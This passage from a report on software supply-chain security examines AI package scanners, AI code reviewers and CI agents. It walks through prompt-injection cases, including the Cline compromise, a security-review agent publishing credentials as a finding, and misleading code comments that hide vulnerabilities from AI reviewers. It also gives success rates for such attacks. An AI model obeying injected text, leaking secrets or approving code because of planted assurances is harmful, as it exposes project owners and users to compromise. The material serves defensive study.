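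A language model could do this second check. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the malicious releases, about 50 releases a day would remain, 90% of them malicious. This assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the first scanner's, but both may well flag a legitimate program that handles passwords and contacts a server. Guo and colleagues found that combining tools could raise the F1 to 97.02%, only about one point above IntelGuard alone, and that adding a tool with many false alarms could worsen a good tool's results.

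Automatic blocking is easier for a company than for a registry. A company that installs 100 new releases a day would face about one false alarm, and could usually keep the old version while somebody checked the new one. A registry could reduce the harm from its mistakes by holding a suspicious release for a few hours instead of deleting it.

### The agent-framework compromise

An attack in November 2026 shows how fast detection can be. Microsoft's agent-framework is a Python package for building AI agents, with about 190,000 downloads a month. An attacker published a malicious release on PyPI at 20:35 UTC on November 17. The release stole credentials whenever Python started on a machine where it was installed, even if no program used agent-framework. The attacker published a second at 21:08, as Read (2026) reports in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* for the security company Wiz.

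Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the security company detected each release within three minutes of its publication. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) lists reports from eight security companies, including Endor Labs and Wiz. Both releases were gone from PyPI by about 21:20, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*. Read confirms only that neither was available at 21:30.

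The timing alone doesn't show whether a language model flagged the release, and a simple rule might have been enough. Read points out that the project's repository had no release matching the first malicious one. The project normally published two forms of the package together with a matching version of its core component. This time it appeared to have published only one form, and the core component was unchanged. A program that compared the release with the project's history could have detected all of this without analyzing what the code did.

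Microsoft has not said how many people downloaded the malicious releases. Taylor (2026), in the company's November 25 statement, *Microsoft agent Framework repository update*, says only that they were available for a short time. At the package's average rate of about four downloads a minute, there would have been about 200 downloads in 45 minutes. The true number could be higher, because the releases were available during US working hours, or lower, because developers who had pinned an older version would not have received either release. At the same average rate, there would have been more than 6,000 downloads in a full day.

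Read found that the service the attacker used to collect stolen data captured at most 50 transmissions. Each could contain working credentials for a company's cloud services or build pipeline, so even this small number could lead to serious break-ins.

Most of the 45 minutes passed after detection. If PyPI had blocked each release after three minutes, there would have been about 26 downloads at the average rate, instead of 200. Faster AI detection could therefore have prevented few of the downloads. Acting on the alarm sooner would have prevented more, but the base-rate problem is a good reason for a registry to hesitate before blocking releases automatically.

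Removing the first release also didn't stop the attacker from publishing the second, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). The second used different file names, so a search for the first release's files would have missed it. To end an attack like this, a registry has to suspend publishing for the whole project until its owner has regained control.

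The cleanup took much longer than the attack. Taylor advised anyone who had installed either release to treat the machine as compromised, rebuild it and replace every credential it could reach. He also warned that copies of the releases might remain in caches and companies' internal mirrors. Microsoft closed the project's repository as a precaution, although the malicious code had never been in it. Two weeks after the attack, Microsoft had given no date for reopening the repository, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026).

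Still, 45 minutes is a short exposure compared with the 29 days curl needed to ship a fix for a severe flaw, or the three months companies typically take to patch exploited vulnerabilities. Any company that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided both malicious ones.

### Packages designed to pass inspection

The agent-framework attacker left clues that a scanner could find quickly. The attacker in another campaign, which began on September 25, 2026, hid the malicious code more carefully. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reports that the attacker divided the malicious function between pairs of packages from different accounts, so a scanner that examined one package at a time would find nothing clearly wrong. The code also stayed inactive unless it appeared to be running in a real developer's project, so a sandbox test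 could miss it. Some of the packages also did useful work.

A model that examined both packages together might have recognized the attack, but PyPI has hundreds of thousands of packages, too many to check every pair. The model could instead check the combinations that developers install, which a company can see in its own projects more easily than a registry can.

Attackers can also include text in a package to mislead the model that judges it, and they can keep trying until a package gets through. If a scanner catches 95% of malicious packages and an attacker publishes 20 that differ enough for their chances of being caught to be independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. The attacker loses little on the failed packages beyond some accounts and the time needed to write them, and AI can reduce that time.

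So far, most attackers haven't tried to evade detection. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the malware in their collection used no evasion technique, which they attribute to the lack of mandatory scanning before publication. On average, the detection tools caught only 51.7% of the packages that checked whether they were running in a test environment.

Malware can also become harder to detect by becoming simpler. One tool trained on earlier malware caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023, because attackers had switched to short programs that statistically resembled legitimate ones. A language model that analyzes what the code does may handle this change better than a tool that counts the code's features.

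If npm scanned every package before publication, it would stop many of today's careless attacks, but it would also give attackers a reason to disguise their packages and a quick way to test whether the disguise worked. Once a registry used scanners to decide what to publish, their detection rates would therefore probably fall below those measured on today's malware.

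## AI review of code changes

An AI code reviewer can check a change while the project can still reject it, whereas a registry scanner checks a release that already exists. The argument for AI review as a defense depends on it catching flaws that human reviewers miss. Recent tests support this for accidental flaws, but there is less evidence on deliberate sabotage, and it is less encouraging.

Human reviewers have more to read than they used to. Monthly commits (saved changes) on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August, according to figures cited in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

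### What a reviewer reads and decides

An AI reviewer usually receives the diff, a list of the lines that a change adds and removes, along with the author's title and description of the change. Some can also open other files, search the project's history and run the code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a full copy of each project. The agents spent 75% of their turns reading and searching, and only 8% running code.

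A diff often lacks the facts needed to judge it. Suppose someone adds a function for downloading old logs to the volunteer's logging library. The new lines may look fine, but every similar function in the library first checks the caller's identity, and this one doesn't. A reviewer can find the flaw only by comparing the change with unchanged code. Other relevant facts, such as how an outside service behaves, may not be in the project.

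Most AI reviewers advise a person, who decides whether to merge the change. If the tool misses a flaw, the person can still find it. If an AI reviewer can approve changes itself, an attacker has to deceive only the model. Software developers disagree about whether to allow changes without human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes an instruction from the company StrongDM that people must not review its code, while guidelines from the Linux distribution Debian require human review of every change.

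### How many flaws AI reviewers catch

Not long ago, AI reviewers were poor at catching security flaws. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested Copilot's review feature on vulnerable open-source code. The feature frequently missed serious flaws such as SQL injection and commented mostly on style and typing errors.

Yang and colleagues measured much better results in 2026. Their benchmark contains 1,000 code changes that each introduced a known bug, taken from 98 open-source projects. People had caught half of the bugs during review and the other half only after merging. The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its top five findings for each change. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

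The agent caught 71.9% of the benchmark's bugs and human reviewers caught 50%, but the 50% was set when the benchmark was put together, so these figures don't show that the agent beat the reviewers. Its catch rate on bugs that had slipped past the projects' own review, 64.2%, is more useful. It missed about 20% of the bugs that reviewers had caught. Combining both sets of findings would catch 82.1% of all the bugs.

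The benchmark includes bugs of every kind, not only security flaws, although the agents did better on severe ones. The public bugs may also have appeared in the models' training data. On 800 changes from two private codebases, which the models could not have seen, the detection rate was up to 25.5 percentage points lower. Fewer of the private bugs were visible in the diff alone (23%, against 46% of the public ones), but Yang and colleagues calculate that this explains only a fifth of the gap. The benchmark does not measure false alarms. Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, and nobody checked how many of those that did not match a known bug were real.

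Chen and colleagues tested reviewers specifically on security flaws, and recorded both whether a reviewer blocked the change and whether it identified the actual flaw. They compared CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer with more than 300,000 installations on GitHub, with their own tool, PRGuard, on 31 vulnerable changes. Nineteen came from project histories, and PRGuard had discovered the other twelve in an earlier run with a different model.

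| Reviewer | Changes blocked (of 31) | Actual flaw named, project histories (of 19) | Actual flaw named, PRGuard's discoveries (of 12) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeRabbit | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| PRGuard, using DeepSeek | 22 | 12 | 10 |

PRGuard's whole lead comes from the 12 cases it helped select, so the comparison is weak evidence that it is the better tool. The other 19 cases are more informative about AI review in general. They were incomplete security fixes that the projects had accepted, so whoever reviewed them had missed the remaining flaw. Each tool found 12 of the 19 (63%), close to the 64.2% that Yang and colleagues measured for bugs of all kinds.

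CodeRabbit blocked eight of the 31 changes for the wrong reason. In one production case, a reviewer flagged how a program displayed secrets, but the real flaw let users of one project reach another project's data. Fixing only the problem named in the review would have left that flaw in place. CodeRabbit identified the flaw in 16 of the 24 cases where the evidence was in files the change touched, and in none of the seven where the evidence was elsewhere.

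CodeQL, a widely used conventional scanner, did worse. It had rules that applied to 21 of the 31 cases but identified none of the actual flaws.

Chen and colleagues also tested 50 harmless changes, each containing the complete fix for one of the vulnerable changes. PRGuard wrongly blocked four or five (8% to 10%), depending on the model. Ordinary changes probably cause fewer false alarms, since all 50 involved security-sensitive code. CodeRabbit wrongly blocked none, but it reviewed only six. A tool that wrongly blocks a quarter of harmless changes would block none of six nearly one time in five.

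### The XZ Utils backdoor

All of these flaws were either honest mistakes or the result of researchers partly removing real fixes. The backdoor in XZ Utils is a much harder case. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used this compression software, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

One person had maintained XZ Utils since 2009. In October 2021 a contributor under the name Jia Tan began sending the project small improvements. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs what followed. In 2022, accounts that were probably fake pressured the maintainer through the project's mailing list, and Jia Tan gained permission to change the code directly. Over the next year Jia Tan took on much of the routine work, including translations and the build system. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software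 Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects.

The backdoor, added in February and March 2024, would have given anyone with a particular secret key access to affected Linux servers. A Microsoft database developer discovered it on March 28 after noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time.

| Part of the campaign | Where it was | What a reviewer of individual changes could have noticed |
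| --- | --- | --- |
| A change to another project, libarchive, in November 2021 | Public source code | A less secure function replacing a safer one |
| A feature that the backdoor later relied on, from another account | Public source code | A plausible change that made the software slightly faster |
| The backdoor's code | Binary test files in the repository | New files with no readable source |
| The build instructions that activated it | Only the release package | Nothing |
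| Pressure on the maintainer | The mailing list | Nothing |

An AI reviewer would have had a good chance of catching the weakness in the libarchive change. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports that people approved and merged the change without noticing anything suspicious, though it is unclear whether it was connected to the backdoor. The weakness was visible in the diff, and Yang and colleagues found that agents are much better at catching such bugs than others. But a warning would probably have led people to correct the code without suspecting the contributor, since careless contributors make the same mistake.

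The test files would have been harder to judge. A compression library needs unusual files to test against, so adding some was normal, and they contained no source code for a model to analyze. A cautious reviewer could have asked how Jia Tan made them.

No review of changes in the repository could have found the altered build instructions, because Jia Tan added them only to the package that users received. A vetting tool that compared the package with the repository might have found them. But Przymus and Durieux point out that release packages normally differ from the repository, so the tool would have had to recognize one malicious difference among legitimate ones.

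An advisory tool might also have sent its warnings to the attacker, because by 2024 Jia Tan was a maintainer who could publish releases. Requiring someone else to approve every change and release would have helped more, but a project with one overworked volunteer has trouble finding a second reviewer. An AI reviewer could fill that role only if the attacker couldn't overrule it or switch it off.

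### Text that changes a verdict

Jia Tan had to persuade people in order to plant the XZ Utils backdoor, but an attacker facing an AI reviewer can try to mislead the model with code comments and change descriptions.

The most reassuring study is *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, by Thornton (2026). It tested eight models on 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability, and added comments falsely claiming that the code was safe. Detection rates changed by −5 to +4 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. Without comments, the five commercial models caught 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) notes that, despite the small overall changes, the same study reports 28 cases in which comments caused a model to miss the vulnerability.

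Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found a larger effect with a different kind of text. They gave 11 model configurations 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable version and a repaired one, along with notes that appeared to come from a code-analysis tool. When the notes falsely said that a safety check was present, the models' detection rate for real flaws was up to 19 points lower than with true notes. Notes that falsely said a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. This difference helps attackers, who want a model to believe that harmful code is safe.

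Attackers do even better when they can revise their text. Liu and Gao describe an experiment in which Alexopoulos and colleagues refined misleading pull request descriptions over repeated attempts and hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems in production use. Cruder text sometimes backfired by arousing suspicion. Thornton used fixed comments and did not model attackers who adapt, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. An attacker who can run the same reviewer privately can refine text as Alexopoulos and colleagues did.

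Honest developers can mislead a model too. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, from the browser-testing project Selenium, a comment and the description both gave the code's intended behavior, but the code did something else. Every model accepted the code.

In March 2026 Cloudflare found that customers had filled scripts on its platform with messages addressed to AI scanners. For *Adversarial deception* (2026), Cloudflare added such messages to 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and tested whether seven models could detect them. In the conditions most favorable to the attacker, average detection fell from 67% to 53%. Detection by one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%. Large amounts of such text, however, made most models more suspicious.

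File size affected detection more than persuasive messages did. With or without the messages, the models detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes. Some of the best published scores for package vetting come from short packages, so they may overstate how well models detect malicious code in large ones.

According to *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer* (Wes, 2026), no one knows how often such text works on real package reviewers. When the deception succeeds, the reviewer marks the package as clean, so the tool's owner may never learn of it.

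Several defenses help, but none works in every case. Telling a model to be skeptical did not reliably help in Liu and Gao's tests. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes were false, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant.

Thornton's most successful method was to add a conventional scanner's findings to the model's instructions, which raised detection to 96.9% and recovered 47% of the flaws that models had missed. But Thornton had confirmed beforehand that such scanners could detect every flaw in the test, so the hints were correct. Liu and Gao's results show the danger of misleading hints, and even their true notes improved accuracy by only about two points.

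Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before the model reads the code. In Thornton's tests, weaker models performed worse without comments, because accurate comments contain useful context. A less drastic rule lets the model read comments but not count them as evidence. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* reports that Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, follows this rule and dismisses a finding only on evidence from the source code.

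### Whether people check less

People may check less carefully once an AI has approved a change. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, a 2024 workplace study of an automated reviewer, one developer feared that colleagues would assume the bot had already reported any problem.

Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 46% said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient. In another part of the survey, 47% said they fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 19% said less often. They may be checking less because of the number and size of changes rather than because they trust the AI reviewer. However, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made it worse.

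These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not measure how many flaws the developers missed. An experiment with expert developers, which Yang and colleagues summarize, came closer to measuring this. Reviewers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The AI reviews also changed where they looked. Yang and colleagues calculated the 82.1% for people and an agent together by assuming that neither affects the other, so a real team may catch less.

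If people check code less carefully because an AI also reviews it, the effect on security depends on the kinds of flaws the AI has to catch. Suppose careful human reviewers catch half of all flaws and an AI reviewer catches 70%. If the two are independent, they would catch 85% together. If people stopped checking altogether, the project would still catch 70%, more than people caught alone.

If an attacker can refine misleading text until the AI catches only 3% of malicious changes, careful human reviewers and the AI together still catch just over half. But if the AI's approval leads reviewers to catch only 10% of what it misses, the total falls to about 13%, far below the 50% they would have caught without the AI. Relying on AI approval can therefore make a project worse at stopping sabotage even as it gets better at stopping accidents.

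### Shared blind spots

Using a second model would help most if it missed different flaws from the first. When Yang and colleagues tried combining models, one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught an average of 57.3% of the bugs. Pooling three runs of the same model raised this to 60.8%, while pooling runs from three different models reached only 59.8%. This suggests that the models miss many of the same bugs, although the model that merged the three reviews may also have discarded some correct findings.

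Other results also suggest that different models make similar mistakes. Thornton found that models repeatedly missed certain kinds of flaw, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two operations, whatever the comments said. Liu and Gao tested models from four vendors and found that, as a group, they trusted false assurances more than false alarms. However, the models' mistakes do not overlap completely. In some comparisons, the newer model missed up to 8.9% of the bugs that the older one had caught.

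Shared blind spots matter more for sabotage than for accidents because an attacker can search for them. If 1,000 projects each have a reviewer that misses 30% of malicious changes, and the misses are independent, an attacker who sends all of them the same kind of change gets past about 300. If every project uses the same model with the same settings, the change will tend to pass everywhere or nowhere. An attacker with access to that model can test changes privately and send only one that passes, which could get past nearly all 1,000.

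This is an inference from how the tools work, and none of these studies measured it across real projects. Differences in settings and project-specific instructions would reduce the effect. A shared model also lets a vendor fix a weakness for every customer at once, if someone notices it.

A human reviewer probably adds more variety than a second model. For about a fifth of the bugs in the human half of Yang and colleagues' set, a person had caught the bug and the best agent failed to. People were also better than agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. That benefit disappears if the person approves whatever the model has approved.

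## AI security agents turned against the projects that run them

Many agents in build pipelines can run commands, edit files or use credentials, and an attacker who takes control of one gains those powers. Researchers have done this in tests on agents from Anthropic, Google, GitHub and OpenAI. The best-documented real attack hit Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, and ended in an unauthorized release in February 2026.

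### Three conditions

An AI agent becomes dangerous to its owner when it reads text from strangers, can reach secrets or sensitive systems, and can change something or send information out. In June 2026 Microsoft advised that an agent in a build pipeline should meet at most two of these three conditions, a guideline it calls the Agents Rule of Two.

Suppose the volunteer who maintains the logging library sets up an agent to review pull requests. If the agent reads strangers' changes and posts comments but has no access to secrets, an attacker can make it post nonsense or approve bad code. If it holds the publishing credential but reads only what the volunteer writes, a stranger can't influence it through what it reads. If it reads strangers' changes and can see the credential but can't publish, post or connect to other systems, an attacker can't use or collect the credential. An agent that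 reads strangers' changes, can see the credential, and can publish or send data out can be made to publish the attacker's code or hand over the credential.

Agents in build pipelines tend to meet all three conditions because of the work they do. A review agent has to read strangers' changes. The pipeline usually gives it a token for the repository, and it needs a key to pay for its language model. It also has to report its findings, and on a public project anyone can read its comments, so an ordinary comment can leak a secret. Microsoft points out that a public project's pipeline configuration is public too, so an attacker can check what an agent can do before attacking.

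*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the problem is. GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running build pipelines, and a workflow is a task that it runs automatically, for example when someone opens a pull request. In 13,392 workflows that use AI, the researchers confirmed 496 exploitable weaknesses, or about one for every 27 workflows. Of these weaknesses, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers prioritized reporting 187 of these. By the time they wrote the paper, they had received 26 replies, and 24 cases had been accepted or fixed.

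Not all of the 496 exploitable workflows would let an attacker take over a project. The researchers count a workflow as exploitable if a stranger's text can influence what it does, from running commands to choosing the labels on a bug report. Their main example, from OpenAI's Codex repository, is an agent that chooses labels. The count could also be too low, since an automated search can miss weaknesses.

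Projects often have no easy way to control who can trigger an agent. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 reusable components that GitHub users might choose for AI work and found that only 21 offered a setting for this. Many of the others don't need one, because 301 contained no language model and most of the rest only returned text. But 160 could take actions, and even if all 21 components with the setting were among them, 87% of the 160 would lack it.

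### The Cline compromise

Cline's coding assistant is open source and has more than five million installations. On December 21, 2025, the company added an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to answer and sort issues, which are public bug reports and feature requests from users. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and it could run commands. It was only partly an AI defender because it handled every kind of report, but an agent that sorts security reports would need much the same access to strangers' text.

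The security company Aikido had already warned publicly about the danger of giving AI agents powerful tools and credentials while they read text from strangers, as *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported on December 4. The article says the weakness affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but describes no theft from any of them.

According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), Cline's agent could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change code or publish anything. However, it shared a cache (files that workflows reuse to save time) with the workflow that published nightly test versions. Anyone who controlled the agent could tamper with that cache to reach the publishing credentials, which also worked for ordinary releases.

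In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes finding this weakness in late December. He tested it on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own model key, and the agent followed the injected instructions in every attempt. He reported it to Cline on January 1 and followed up three times without getting a substantive reply. He published the details on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a statement from Khan that he did not overtly test Cline's own repository.

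Someone else had already attacked Cline. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used archived GitHub records to trace an account that Khan says was not his. On January 28, twelve days before Khan's disclosure, the account opened an issue on Cline's repository with text that closely matched Khan's tests, then closed it about five minutes later. Khan's test copy was public, and Bargury concludes that the attacker found the method there. Private disclosure failed both because Cline did not act on Khan's report and because his test exposed the weakness.

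Khan later noticed that Cline's nightly workflow had failed between January 31 and February 3 in ways that suggested tampering. On February 10 an anonymous person wrote to him claiming to hold working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Cline told him the next day that it had replaced all of its publishing credentials, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. The company says it checked an npm management page that listed no active tokens, but that page did not show the stolen one.

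On February 17 someone used that token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except that it installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Bargury thinks this looks more like a researcher's demonstration than a criminal campaign. The evidence that the token came from the attack on the project's own agent is strong but circumstantial. It consists of the timing and the matching method, and Khan at first called that agent only the most obvious way in.

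The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the release, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of affected machines may differ, because build pipelines may download the same package repeatedly and mirrors also copy it. The program normally had about 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours, so the release seems to have been downloaded at the usual rate. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, which confirms that at least some of the downloads ran.

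Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low. That rating reflects the attacker's choice of program, and the same access could have delivered one that stole credentials from every developer who updated. The editor extension, which most Cline users have, was unaffected, as The Hacker News reported. But if the anonymous email was truthful, an attacker may have been able to publish a malicious version of the extension too, until Cline replaced the OpenVSX credential.

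Detection was again much faster than the response. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after publication. Cline withdrew it almost eight hours later.

The AI agent gave the attacker a way in, but ordinary mistakes made the incident much worse. If Cline had acted on Khan's report within four weeks, the attack on January 28 would have failed. If Cline had deleted the right token on February 9, the attacker could not have used it on February 17.

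### Tests on other agents

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University disclosed that text in pull requests, issues and comments could make three widely used agents reveal credentials. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, is an AI defender whose only job is to look for flaws in proposed changes. It published the credentials as a security finding. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how each vendor responded.

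| Vendor | Agent | Payment to the researchers | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Rated the problem critical and blocked one tool |
| Google | Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added warnings to the agent's instructions |
| GitHub | Copilot Agent | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation |

Anthropic's and Google's changes left all three conditions in place. Guan thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different text, but had not tried to fully bypass the fix. GitHub's agent was somewhat harder to attack because someone at the project first had to assign the attacker's issue to it.

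None of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* (Microsoft owns GitHub). Guan says in Lyons (2026), *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that some users had pinned a vulnerable version. Maintainers who haven't heard about a vulnerability have little reason to update.

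One of GitHub's defaults limits the damage. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub does not normally give secrets to a workflow that runs on a pull request from a stranger's copy of the project. Projects are more exposed if they have chosen a setting that gives such workflows secrets, or if their agents respond to issues and comments, as Cline's did.

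Microsoft's June analysis described a different weakness, in the component that runs Claude Code inside GitHub workflows. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands and removed secrets from its environment, but the tool that reads files ran outside that isolation. In a lab test, Microsoft's researchers got the agent to read its own model key and reveal it in an altered form that GitHub's secret scanner did not detect. They reported this on April 29, and Anthropic blocked access to the files involved on May 5.

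An AI model working for an hour without the source code found nothing useful. The researchers then gave it the code, directed its work and checked its findings, and together they found the weakness. A vendor can do the same before releasing an agent, but so can attackers if they have access to the code.

Microsoft began this work after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one attempt, a request that looked like a feature proposal led an agent to open a pull request that added malicious code to a documentation page. If someone had merged it, the page could have stolen visitors' login sessions. The repository was a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

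In further tests, presented at the Black Hat conference in August, the security company Novee attacked Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's coding agents in the vendors' own repositories, with default settings. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and changed which inputs its agent trusts when nobody is supervising it. This time Anthropic assigned a CVE number. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a similar attack on Claude Code and Codex that let an attacker run code on the defender's machine while the agents were searching code for vulnerabilities, the task defenders most want them for.

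*GitInject* (2026) tried eleven kinds of attack in real GitHub workflows, on repositories created for the purpose. At least one attack succeeded against each of the four AI providers tested, so the problem isn't limited to one company. The result doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because the researchers chose the configurations and needed only one success per provider.

Apart from the Cline attack, these are all demonstrations, or attempts with no known victims. The real number of compromises could be higher, because a victim might not notice a stolen credential. But attackers don't need AI agents to break into build pipelines. The account that attacked Cline had targeted a New Relic test repository a day earlier through a conventional flaw. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes a September campaign that placed at least 83 malicious posts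 in 61 repositories, aimed at workflows that insert outsiders' text directly into commands. Investigators found evidence that the attacker's commands ran in two cases.

### Removing a condition

Proponents of AI agents can reply that most of these attacks depended on access the agents did not need. A project can remove any one of the three conditions, but it gives up something different in each case.

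| Condition removed | How a project can do it | What the attacker can still do | What the project loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text from strangers | Run the agent only on changes from trusted contributors | Gain trust first, as Jia Tan did at XZ Utils | AI review of the contributions it knows least about |
| Access to secrets | Run the agent in isolation, with public code and no credentials | Cause a wrong verdict or misleading comments | Help that depends on private code or other systems |
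| Power to act or send | Let the agent choose only from a fixed list of verdicts | Cause a wrong verdict | Explanations, suggested fixes and automatic repairs |

A read-only agent can still leak secrets. In July, Noma Security showed that GitHub's own Agentic Workflows could leak private code (Levi, *GitLost*). An attacker with no account at the target organization could post an issue in one of its public repositories, and the agent would copy information from the private ones into a public comment. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) explains that the attack worked because the agent had permission to read everything the organization owned. It reports no confirmed attacks of this kind. In June, Microsoft had recommended the design of these workflows as a model for isolating untrusted text. The design may still be sound, but a project that follows it also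 has to restrict what its agents can read.

Keeping secrets away from the agent is usually the best choice for a public project, since the agent can still read changes submitted by strangers and explain what it finds. The agent does need a key for the language model, but a separate program can hold that key and pass along the agent's requests without exposing it to the agent. If the key leaks anyway, it can do much less harm than a publishing credential, as long as it has narrow permissions and a spending limit.

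Isolation has to cover everything the agent can write to. Cline restricted its agent's permissions but left it sharing a cache with a workflow that could publish. Novee's attack on Codex used an instruction file that the agent could change at one stage and would follow at the next. OpenAI responded by separating the stages in its own repository. Willison (2026) endorses advice from the security researcher Johann Rehberger to run unattended agents in a sandbox, restrict their network connections, monitor them and keep credentials out of their reach.

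Limiting an agent to a fixed list of answers helps only if the program that reads the answer treats it as untrusted. Wang and colleagues found workflows in which the model had no dangerous powers of its own, but a later script acted on whatever the model wrote. If the script accepts only "bug", "question" or "feature", an attacker who manipulates the model can only choose among those three labels.

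Human approval can stop an attack if the attacker has no way around it. In Microsoft's documentation example, someone would have had to merge the change. Cline also required a maintainer to approve production releases, but the stolen token let the attacker publish without that approval. Cline has since switched its npm publishing to OpenID Connect, which lets a workflow prove its identity instead of storing a long-lasting token. This would have prevented an attacker from using a stolen token a week after Cline thought it had deleted the token, but an attacker who controls the publishing workflow while it runs could still misuse it.

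How well approval works also depends on the approver's attention. Someone who has to confirm dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading them, much as developers worry that they check code less carefully once an AI has reviewed it. It is better to require approval only before an agent merges code, uses a credential or publishes a release.

### How often injection works

Developers can also train models to ignore injected instructions and add filters around the models. Anthropic publishes measurements of how well these defenses work for its own models. The figures below for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The others come from The Decoder, which reports results on a test by the security company Gray Swan.

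| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
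| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

An agent's vulnerability depends more on its setting than on which model it uses. In February, the same model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but most persistent attacks succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Added safeguards reduced successful attacks in the graphical setting by about a quarter, which helps but does not replace limiting access.

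Newer models resist attacks better. Opus 5 resisted all attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents, in which the attacker adjusts the text after each failure, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models.

Repeated attempts raise the risk, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 200. The measured rate was 78.6%, so in some scenarios the attacks failed however often the attacker tried. Assuming 0.41% is the rate for a single attempt on Fable 5, the chance of at least one success in 200 could be as high as 56% if every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, or as low as 0.41% if attacks always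 succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest. An owner would need to know which kind of scenario their own agent's situation resembles.

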